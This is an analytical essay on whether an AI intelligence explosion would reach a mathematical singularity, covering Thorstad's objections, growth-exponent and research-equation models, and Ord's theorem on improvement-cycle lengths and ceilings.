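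Thorstad began by arguing that sustained accelerating growth is so unusual that any claim of it should start with a low probability and need strong evidence. His example is world population. It grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that in one famous 1960 model it became infinite in 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This objection is powerful against Nick Bostrom, who argued that the rise to superintelligence would most likely take between minutes and a few years. It is weaker against Chalmers, who allowed decades, because steady growth of 17% a year would be enough to raise intelligence a hundredfold in thirty years. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers defined an intelligence explosion as a "rapid increase" to superintelligence but did not say how rapid. Part of the dispute is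 therefore about which claim is being assessed, and more data would not settle that part.

Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. He argues that the difficulty lies in the problem, so it would remain even if AI researchers were much better than human ones. He is right, but his conclusion does not follow from this alone. Progress slows only if ideas become harder to find faster than research effort grows, and in an intelligence explosion each improvement in AI adds to that effort. Ord shows that a standard economic model can produce explosive growth even if ideas get harder to find, and Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include this effect. Only measurement can show whether research effort would grow fast enough to outweigh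 the increasing difficulty.

The third objection concerns bottlenecks. In Thorstad's example, if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. He expected some steps to resist improvement, such as mining materials and building factories, and wrote in his summary that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. But the bottleneck in his example only limits the speedup and doesn't halt the process. Ord similarly distinguishes a limit on how quickly each round of improvement can happen from a limit on how good AI can become. If every round takes at least a month but still improves AI by the same percentage, growth continues exponentially. This kind of bottleneck rules out Bostrom's fastest scenarios but leaves Chalmers's timescale open. How much of AI research resists speeding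 up is also an empirical question.

Physical limits are Thorstad's fourth reason for doubt. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat when engineers push too much energy through them, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers agreed that physics rules out infinite intelligence, but replied that what matters is how far the limits lie above human beings. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought us close to them. This is a good reply about the limits of physics, but a particular approach to AI could stop improving much earlier. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the information in the available training data. Nobody knows how high these ceilings are, and an explosion might end at any of them, well short of AI++.

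Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources used to produce it, which is partly a question of fact and partly one of measurement. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cited a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance.

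Whether progress counts as linear or exponential depends on the scale. Ord points out that a chess program's Elo score is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. If a program's Elo score rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. This weakens the evidence from chess and Go, but it does not by itself explain the results for weather and oil, where researchers do not use Elo scores.

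Chalmers had conceded something similar about intelligence in general. If his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he required a scale that fits our intuitive sense of what counts as far more intelligent. No experiment can show that one such scale is the true one. But switching to a logarithmic scale would not change whether intelligence rises without limit or levels off. Researchers can also avoid choosing a scale by asking what successive systems can do, such as whether each generation can solve design problems that the previous one could not.

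Even on an agreed scale, Thorstad's data are about how much performance an increase in computing power brings, whereas Chalmers's proportionality thesis is about how much design ability an increase in intelligence brings. An explosion needs the whole loop to work, so a weak link between computing power and intelligence could stop it even if the thesis were true. But designers might also find better algorithms that raise intelligence without more computing power, and we can't judge from transistor counts how far that would go.

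### The case for sustained growth

Thorstad's objections were reasons to expect growth to slow. He also examined the evidence Chalmers and Bostrom had offered for sustained growth and found it thin.

Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is a remark about Alan Turing. He suggested that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed "nothing of importance". Thorstad replied that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns will hold up over many generations. He added that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but could not design a computer, which suggests that greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability. Restating the argument in terms of design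 ability alone doesn't help much, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and the gap between Turing and an average person may not have been small.

These criticisms are convincing. They show that the proportionality thesis lacks support, not that it is false, and Chalmers had claimed only "some plausibility" for it. But the 49 generations in the earlier example need much better evidence than one successful design.

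Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a more detailed argument, which Thorstad summarised in an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, adjusted for quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Intelligence grows explosively if optimization power stays high while recalcitrance stays low.

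Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers might quickly make the first brain emulation simpler and faster, and AI systems might absorb vast libraries or run on better hardware. Thorstad found these developments plausible but saw no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce superintelligence, and he noted that humanity already has the Library of Congress. Bostrom also suggested that a single software insight might be enough, or that AI systems might begin to improve rapidly once their general reasoning became good enough. Thorstad answered that these suggestions restate the hypothesis without giving evidence for it.

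The most precise part of Bostrom's case uses Moore's law. Suppose that a constant amount of human effort doubles a system's intelligence every 18 months. The same effort adds 1 unit of intelligence, then 2, then 4, so the effort needed per unit halves each time intelligence doubles. Now suppose that the system takes over its own design, and that its effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. Each doubling of intelligence then doubles the effort applied and halves the effort needed per unit, so intelligence rises four times as fast. In Bostrom's model, it grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

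Thorstad objected that both historical assumptions are false. Intelligence had not doubled every 18 months, and human effort had not stayed constant. By 2014, doubling the power of chips took about eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971. He concluded that recalcitrance had been rising.

For chips, this conclusion doesn't follow from his figures. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for each added unit, but the eighteenfold rise is in the effort needed for each doubling. A doubling added a few thousand transistors in the early 1970s and billions in the 2010s. Even so, engineers needed many thousands of times less effort for each added transistor, so recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense had fallen greatly, though not quite as fast as he assumed.

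Thorstad's other objection is more serious. Bostrom's calculation requires that intelligence itself doubled every 18 months, and the growth in transistor counts does not show that it did. A defender of the argument would need a measure of intelligence that doubled at roughly that rate, and evidence that a system scoring twice as high on it would be about twice as good at designing its successor.

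## When a growth model reaches infinity in finite time

In most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion, the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. In Bostrom's model, each doubling of a system's intelligence made intelligence rise four times as fast, which is why the model reached infinity at a fixed date. If each doubling had only doubled the speed, the result would have been ordinary exponential growth.

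### Growth as a power of capability

The simplest version of the loop is

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is capability, meaning intelligence in some models and the efficiency of AI software in others. The left-hand side is the rate at which A rises. The positive constant k sets the overall speed, and p is the growth exponent. Doubling A multiplies the rate by 2^p. Bostrom's model has p = 2, so doubling A quadruples the rate.

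To solve the equation, rewrite it as A^(−p) dA = k dt and integrate both sides from the start, when capability is A₀, to time t. For every p except 1, this gives

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

If p is below 1, the quantity in square brackets rises linearly with time and the outer exponent is positive. Capability then grows roughly as a power of time, so any exponential will overtake it in the end. Capability grows linearly when p = 0 and eventually as the square of time when p = 1/2.

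If p equals 1, the formula fails because it divides by zero. The equation is then dA/dt = kA, and its solution is the exponential A₀e^(kt).

If p is above 1, the bracket falls in a straight line, and the outer exponent is negative, so A rises as the bracket shrinks. The bracket reaches zero at

t* = 1/[(p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)]

and A passes every finite level before that date. This is a finite-time singularity. The expression kA₀^(p−1) is the proportional growth rate at the start. If we call it g, the formula becomes t* = 1/[(p − 1)g], so the date depends only on the exponent and the initial growth rate.

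A can reach infinity in a finite time if its doubling times shrink fast enough. Each doubling of A multiplies the proportional growth rate by 2^(p−1). With k and A₀ set to 1, as in the table, the doubling times for p = 2 are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 1. When p = 1/2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.

| p | Solution | A at t = 0.9 | A at t = 1.9 | A at t = 10 |
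|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 1.9 | 2.9 | 11 |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.1 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.5 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| 3/2 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 3.3 | 400 | infinite at t = 2 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 10 | infinite at t = 1 | |

Growth is exponential only when p is exactly 1, yet economists treat this as the normal case. Sandberg noticed that published growth models often seem to use equations chosen to avoid an explosion. He discusses an argument that only p = 1 is plausible, because knowledge should stay finite at every future date and approach zero only in the infinite past. With an exponent above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, and with one below 1, it falls to zero at a definite date in the past. Sandberg answered that nobody should expect such a simplified model to hold for all of time. That seems right, and it removes the main theoretical reason for preferring exponentials,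 though it does not show that the true exponent is above 1.

### The condition for any growth law

The rate of improvement need not be a power of A. A more general equation is

dA/dt = f(A)

where f(A) is positive at every level from A₀ upwards, so that capability never stalls. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

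The model has a singularity at t* if the integral is finite; otherwise, A stays finite at every date. Ord calls this test the blow-up condition, and mathematicians know it as the Osgood condition. For f(A) = kA^p it gives the same answer as before, since the integral of 1/A^p up to infinity is finite only when p is above 1.

The condition covers the whole range of A, including levels nobody has observed. Suppose A starts at 1 and f(A) equals A² up to a level of one million, but 1,000,000 × A above it. Up to one million, capability follows the hyperbolic curve in the last row of the table, and an observer with perfect data would predict a singularity at t = 1. Above one million, capability grows at an enormous but constant proportional rate, so there is no singularity. Ord therefore warns that nobody can tell from returns over a finite period whether a process will explode.

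A rising growth rate is not enough to reach infinity in finite time either. In Ord's example, a measure of intelligence, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but finite at every date.

### A log A and Kurzweil's objection to infinity

The best-known growth law between the exponential and the singular is f(A) = A log A. Let u be the natural logarithm of A. Since u rises at the rate (1/A) × dA/dt, the equation dA/dt = A log A becomes du/dt = u. The logarithm therefore grows exponentially, and

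A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

The law f(A) = A log A produces double-exponential growth. If A starts at 10, it reaches 100 after about 0.7 units of time, 10,000 after another 0.7, and 100 million after another 0.7. The number of zeros doubles each time, but A never becomes infinite, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit. A slightly stronger law, f(A) = A(log A)², does have a singularity.

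Kurzweil preferred the A log A form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec had tried to turn Vinge's ideas into equations. According to Sandberg's account, he began by assuming that computer speed is an exponential function of the world's knowledge, X. If a fixed number of people work unaided, knowledge grows at a steady rate, and computer speed rises exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so that

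dX/dt = e^X

Knowledge then rises slowly for a long time before shooting to infinity. Computer speed follows the hyperbolic curve with p = 2. Moravec decided that the assumed link between knowledge and speed was far too optimistic, but many weaker links still produced a singularity.

Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the technological singularity, thought a mathematical one unlikely. He doubted that anyone could justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds. In his example, the internet's value to him rises with the logarithm of the number of users. Its total value to n users is therefore proportional to n log n, well below the n² of Metcalfe's law, a common rule for valuing networks. He thought historical data might be enough to support double-exponential growth. Ord quotes his objection to anything faster: "It is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge"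 from a finite world.

Sandberg's defence of models that contain infinities also answers this objection. The network example is a better argument, although the value of a network is not the same as the speed of research on it. Ord reached the same form independently. If each of A AI researchers contributes in proportion to log A, because researchers learn a little from one another, their total contribution is proportional to A log A. He adds that even slight duplication of work, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, could easily push growth out of this narrow zone.

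Sandberg found a different gap in Kurzweil's earlier model, from 2001, in which computing resources grow exponentially regardless of knowledge. He saw no reason why knowledge should not increase those resources too. If they rose with even a small power of knowledge, the exponent would exceed 1 and the singularity would return.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two types of growth explosion. In Type I, growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite in finite time. Trammell and Korinek use both terms in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey that also covers less extreme outcomes, such as a permanent rise in the growth rate like the one that followed the Industrial Revolution. Aghion and colleagues read Kurzweil as predicting Type I and Vinge as apparently predicting Type II.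 Their reading of Kurzweil fits what he told Moravec, but their reading of Vinge is doubtful because he offered no growth equation and later said that nothing need become infinite.

The distinction between the two types can also matter less than it appears to. For example, f(A) = A log A has no singularity, while f(A) = A^1.01 has one. If both start at 10, the first reaches 10^281 at about t = 5.6, while the second takes until about t = 97.6 to reach the same level and becomes infinite almost immediately afterwards. At the sizes a physical process could reach, the model without a singularity grows far faster.

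### The research equation from growth economics

Kurzweil and Moravec chose their growth laws largely by intuition. Recent models of AI progress usually start from an equation that economists developed to explain technological progress made by people.

In Paul Romer's influential model of 1990, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this prediction. He proposed a modified version, which modellers of AI now usually write as

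dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, and the other terms have these meanings:

- **L** is research labour, the amount of work that goes into finding new ideas.
- **δ** is the productivity of that labour.
- **λ** describes the returns to adding researchers at the same time. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.
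- **β** describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, or the fishing-out effect. If β = 0, a fixed research team improves technology by the same percentage each year. If β = 1, it adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage. Above 1, even the absolute gains shrink.

With the number of researchers L fixed, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. A constant research workforce therefore cannot sustain exponential growth in technology, let alone produce a singularity.

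Dividing the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate of technology, δL^λ/A^β. This rate stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, so if research labour grows at a rate n, technology must grow at (λ/β)n. The ratio λ/β is the returns ratio, r. If r is 0.5 and research labour grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year in the long run. In Jones's model, long-run growth therefore depends on population growth, because the number of researchers cannot outgrow the population indefinitely.

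### When AI supplies the research labour

AI could remove that restriction, because developers can copy software much faster than people can raise and train children. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that A measures how efficiently their software uses computing power. A laboratory that doubles A can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If C is the amount of computing power, research labour is

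L = CA

Substituting this into the research equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and the equation has the same form as dA/dt = kA^p. The growth exponent is

p = 1 + λ − β

The model has a singularity when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is above 1. In the long run, 1% growth in research labour can sustain r% growth in technology. When AI supplies the labour, improving the technology also increases the labour, so each round of growth supports a faster one if r is above 1 and a slower one if r is below 1.

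Some papers, including Ord's, use the letter r for the exponent p. Here r always means λ/β. r and p cross 1 together but can differ widely elsewhere. For example, if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, r is 2 and p is 1.3.

Aghion and colleagues reached essentially the same result for the automation of research in general. In their example, machines replace people in every research task, so the supply of capital takes the place of research labour. They explain the resulting explosion through a simpler equation,

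dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

which has a singularity at 1/(φA₀^φ) if φ is positive. Their φ corresponds to 1 − β when λ = 1, so a positive φ is the same condition as r above 1. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the approach to several fields of research that improve one another, and find growth explosive when the combined feedback outweighs diminishing returns.

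The returns ratio that economists measure for human research may not carry over to AI. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is fishing-out, which, as Thorstad also argued, would affect AI researchers as much as human ones. The other is the burden of knowledge, which means that as a field grows, people have to learn more before they can add to it. An AI system that can absorb far more existing knowledge might escape much of this burden. If so, β would be lower for AI than for people, and r would be higher. Aghion and colleagues also warn that φ may well be zero or negative, in which case even complete automation produces no singularity.

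### A worked example

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 analysis from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, argues that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use GovAI's central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, as an illustration, and do not offer the resulting dates as forecasts.

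The value of λ is surprising, because a figure above 1 means that doubling research labour more than doubles the rate of progress. Duplicated work cannot produce that result, so something else would have to outweigh it. The value of β means that a fixed amount of labour yields slightly smaller absolute gains as software improves. Together they give

r = 1.40/1.01 ≈ 1.39

p = 1 + 1.40 − 1.01 = 1.39

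The two figures nearly coincide only because β is close to 1.

Suppose that software efficiency starts with a growth rate which, if it stayed constant, would double efficiency every 4.5 months. That rate is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 4.5, or about 0.154 per month. The singularity then arrives after

t* = 1/(0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 16.65 months

Because growth accelerates from the first day, the first doubling takes only 3.94 months. Each later doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months instead, the initial growth rate would be lower and the singularity would arrive after 19.00 months. A forecast therefore needs to specify whether "doubling every 4.5 months" describes the initial growth rate or the length of the first doubling.

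Estimates of r for several branches of AI range from below 1 to above 1, according to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the table, only λ varies, β is 1.01, the initial growth rate is 0.154 per month, and times are in months.

| λ | r | p | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
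| 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 9.9 | 15.5 | 16.6 | 16.65 |
| 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 14.3 | 39.2 | 68.9 | 162.3 |
| 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 15.7 | 51.7 | 119.7 | never |
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 21.8 | 157 | 1,496 | never |

With r at 0.69, the first doubling takes about 5 months, and each later one takes about 24% longer than the one before. Efficiency has no ceiling in this model, but a millionfold gain takes about 125 years, compared with less than 17 months in the first row.

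The two middle rows lie on opposite sides of the threshold, so only one has a singularity. But their tenfold gains arrive less than two months apart, and their thousandfold gains about a year apart. The first two rows both have singularities, but those singularities are more than twelve years apart. Over the next few years, the distance of r from 1 matters much more than whether r is above or below 1.

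### How modellers read the infinity

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes that A will actually become infinite. GovAI's analysis likewise treats infinite progress in finite time as the point at which the model breaks down. As Li and colleagues describe it, the analysis starts with a doubling that takes 4.5 months and shortens each later one by the same factor. It stops after nine doublings, before reaching infinity, for a 512-fold gain in about seventeen months. GovAI's modellers also accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1.

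A model can fail before its singularity and still describe most of the growth that matters. Suppose the true equation is dA/dt = A² − A⁴/10^12, with A starting at 1. The second term slows growth, and Ord suggests a correction of this general form. When A has grown a thousandfold, this term reduces the growth rate by only one part in a million, so dA/dt = A² still fits almost perfectly. When A has grown a millionfold, the two terms are equal and growth stops. The equation without the second term predicts the acceleration correctly but can't predict the limit.

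A logarithmic scale would not remove the singularity, because the logarithm of A becomes infinite on the same date as A. But a real quantity could become infinite without unlimited growth in intelligence. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the error rate fell to zero on a certain date, this average would become infinite on that date, while the share of correct answers would reach 100%. The system might still be unable to do anything outside the tasks being measured.

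All these equations also assume that each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to test a new method, and often has to train a new system, before the improvement can contribute to the next one.

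## Why the length of each improvement cycle matters

In a speed explosion, AI systems design the processors they run on. Suppose the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Chalmers quotes this series from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. An earlier model by Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, was slower and relied on more machines instead of faster ones, though Ord credits him with the two-year series too. The model has two equations:

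dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. The variable x is the computing power a dollar buys, which starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on new machines. When c is 1, the cost of computing halves every four years, which Solomonoff took to be the normal rate. When machines have doubled the community's size, the cost halves every two years.

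Any positive R leads to a singularity. If one year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, c becomes infinite in a little over four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations would break down near that date, but in the 11-year case he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold.

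Both versions assume that computing improves exponentially for a constant amount of research. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the weakest assumption that would produce a singularity. If computers do the research, growth is exponential when their total power rises in proportion to knowledge, but there is a singularity when it rises with the square of knowledge. The square is plausible because knowledge might increase both the power of each computer and the number of computers. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, greatly narrowed the gap between these two cases and ended with a growth law barely faster than proportional, at the edge of a singularity.

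The same threshold appears when we count generations of machines. In the table, the first generation takes two years to design the second, and a generation that runs k times as fast as the first needs 1/k of that time to design its successor.

| Speed of generation n, compared with the first | First four cycles, in years | Total for all cycles |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 2, 2, 2 | no limit |
| n times as fast | 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 | no limit |
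| n² times as fast | 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.125 | about 3.3 years |
| Doubles each generation | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |

In the second row, the cycles shrink towards zero, but too slowly for speed to reach infinity in a finite time. A million generations take about 29 years, and speed grows exponentially with time. Speed reaches infinity sooner in the n² row than in the doubling row because the early gains are larger. The speed-up needs to be only slightly faster than in the second row to reach infinity in a finite time; n log n is still too slow, but n(log n)² is fast enough.

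### Ord's theorem

In the computer-speed example, each gain in capability is also a cut in the length of the next cycle. AI research doesn't have to work this way. A laboratory might train much better systems every year and still need a year to train each one. Ord therefore models the two quantities separately. Aₙ is capability after n turns of the improvement cycle, and Tₙ is the generation time, the length of the nth turn. His theorem is that capability has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

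- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... add up to a finite total;
- the gains in capability add up without limit.

A singularity means that capability passes every finite level before some fixed date. This happens exactly when the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many cycles end before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never exceed its starting level plus that total. If both conditions hold, let t* be the total of the generation times. Capability then passes any given level after finitely many cycles, all of which end before t*.

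Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. A laboratory that squared the capability of its AI every month, starting from 10, would reach 100 after one month, 10,000 after two, and a number with 4,097 digits after a year. Capability would still be finite, because only twelve cycles fit into a year. A second laboratory might also start from 10 but add just 1 unit per cycle, with a first cycle of one month and each later cycle half as long as the one before. It would reach a singularity after two months, because infinitely many of these cycles fit into that time.

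Ord gives an even sharper contrast between two processes. In the first, the cycles last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability has 620 digits after four cycles, but there is no singularity because the cycle lengths have no finite total. In the second, the nth cycle lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to capability. These slightly shorter cycles are enough to produce a singularity after about a hundred times the length of the first cycle.

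As with the continuous equations, the process without a singularity can grow far faster at realistic sizes. By the second laboratory's 170th cycle, a cycle is shorter than the Planck time, below which intervals have no clear meaning in known physics, but capability has reached only 180.

Doubling times can fail to distinguish shorter cycles from larger gains per cycle. A cycle that takes two months and quadruples capability has the same doubling time as one that takes a month and doubles it. In the laboratory that squares capability each cycle, the doubling time falls towards zero although every cycle still takes a month. A falling doubling time is therefore evidence of faster-than-exponential growth, but determining whether a singularity is possible requires knowing the cycle length.

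In the continuous equations, only a narrow range of cases produce super-exponential growth without a singularity. Ord argues that such growth becomes the normal case when improvement comes in separate cycles. For example, the equation dA/dt = A² has a singularity, but adding A² to capability in each fixed-length cycle produces double-exponential growth, which has no singularity.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues reached a similar result by a different route. They started from the research equation of growth economics but assumed that an improvement takes a fixed number of months, D, to reach the AI research workforce. The work done today then depends on how good AI was D months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on how good it is now. Over any period of D months, the workforce depends only on improvements made before the period began, so it is finite and can make only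 finite progress. The same is true of every later period, so capability never becomes infinite, whatever the value of r.

Growth can still be extremely fast. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a millionfold gain becomes a trillionfold gain in that time. The result also assumes that every improvement is delayed, and Li and colleagues note that their proof does not cover a system with a second, instantaneous feedback channel. If AI could shorten the delay, Ord's condition would apply again, and a singularity would be possible if the delay shrank to zero quickly enough.

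### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops take decades, such as inventing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. Developing better methods for pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large body of data, takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of the system, and a model that keeps rewriting it without changing itself would probably soon run out of improvements.

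He doesn't estimate how high the floor is, and this matters a good deal. A floor of one hour would hardly restrain anything, whereas a floor of a year would rule out most of the fast scenarios. The floor also has different effects depending on what each cycle adds. If every cycle adds the same amount, growth settles into a straight line. If every cycle adds the same percentage, it settles into an exponential, which Ord finds quite plausible. He then expects an intelligence explosion to go through these phases:

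0. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the cycle. The growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
2. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but at the pace of machines.
3. Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve bends over into a plateau.

A numerical example illustrates the middle phases. Suppose that each cycle doubles capability, that the first takes six months, and that each later cycle is 10% shorter than the one before. If cycles have no minimum length, they add up to 60 months, at which point capability becomes infinite. Now suppose that no cycle can take less than half a month. Growth is identical in both cases for the first 24 cycles, which take about 55 months and raise capability about 17 million times. An observer who fitted a curve to those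 months would confidently predict a singularity five months later. Instead, growth would settle at 24 doublings a year, compared with two a year at the start, and capability would multiply by about 17 million every year until it neared a ceiling.

Discussions of an intelligence explosion often assume that the ceiling is perfect intelligence. But chips, neural networks and training data all have limits of their own, and existing data lack much of what people know from context or cannot put into words. Ord names three other places where the rise could end:

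- **Intelligence itself.** Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could still lose a game that favours its opponent, and it could not predict some chaotic systems.
- **Intelligence from the available resources.** The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- **The starting system.** The first AI in the series may have limitations that halt its successors before they reach any of the other ceilings.

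The last possibility means that two intelligence explosions might end at different levels, depending on where they began. Growing size and complexity might also slow progress before the systems come close to any kind of perfection.

A plateau or a speed limit would not make the process safe. In Ord's example, AI makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, so society faces ten years of progress every year. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model learns from tasks whose answers a program can check. This seems useful because the figures would help show how near the floor is. They would be harder to interpret if shorter cycles also brought smaller gains, so a regulator would also want to know the gain per cycle.

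### Quantities that reach infinity harmlessly

Some measures of AI progress can become infinite even if intelligence has a ceiling. Ord's example is the average time between mistakes, which engineers call the mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system makes an error on 10% of tasks, and the error rate falls by one percentage point a month. The system completes 10 tasks per error at the start, 20 after five months and 100 after nine. At ten months the error rate reaches zero and the number of tasks per error becomes infinite. That number follows the hyperbolic curve of a singularity, although the share of tasks completed without an error rises in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

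Ord compares this with a mistake physicists once made about black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the choice of coordinates, unlike the infinity at the centre, which remains in any coordinates. A singularity in mean time between failures is likewise a "coordinate singularity", since it disappears when we measure reliability instead.

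The time horizon used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, is similar. It is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's test set perfectly, however long they were. It might still learn poorly from experience, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity. Other systems might solve much harder problems with far less computing power.

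Even unlimited computing power might not be enough in fields where nobody can score the answers automatically, because much recent progress depends on training with such scores. Ord adds that increasing how long a system can work is unlikely to produce the rapidly shrinking cycles his theorem requires. A system that can work without error for a year does not necessarily finish a year's work any sooner. Long time horizons could still help automate more of the research, which might shorten the cycle indirectly.

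### Random ideas and late warnings

All the models so far give a single date once their parameters are set. In the main model of Li and colleagues, which has no deployment delay, improvements arrive at random. Each idea multiplies capability by the same factor, and the average wait for the next idea falls as capability rises. Whether a singularity occurs still depends only on whether r is above 1, but its date becomes a distribution. The distribution is wider when progress comes from a few large ideas than from many small ones, because the random waits average out over many ideas.

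The table compares two sizes of idea, using GovAI's central estimates and the same initial growth rate as before.

| | Each idea improves AI by 1% | Each idea doubles capability |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to the singularity | 16.7 months | 19.0 months |
| Range with 90% probability | 15.5 to 17.9 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| Chance within 12 months | less than 1 in a trillion | 14% |
| Ideas needed to detect acceleration | 130 | 9 |
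| Average time of detection | 6.6 months | 17.3 months |
| Average time left after detection | 10.1 months | 1.7 months |

Li and colleagues warn that these figures are not forecasts either. Nobody has measured the size of an "idea" in their sense, and the model leaves out limits on data and computing power.

The detection rows describe a deliberately easy test. The observer knows the initial rate at which ideas arrive and exactly how fast that rate would climb if progress were accelerating. The observer sees every idea as it arrives and decides once whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If each idea raises capability by 1%, the observer can decide while most of the time is still left. If each idea doubles capability, each waiting time is so variable that the observer needs nine doublings, and by then capability has risen 512-fold.

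Real observers would be worse off in most respects. They see papers, experiments and new models rather than a clean list of effective ideas. They also don't know the initial rate, and not knowing it would raise the number of ideas needed by about 60%, according to a rough calculation in the paper. But they might have evidence that isn't in the model, such as direct reports of how much research AI is doing or how long each training run takes.

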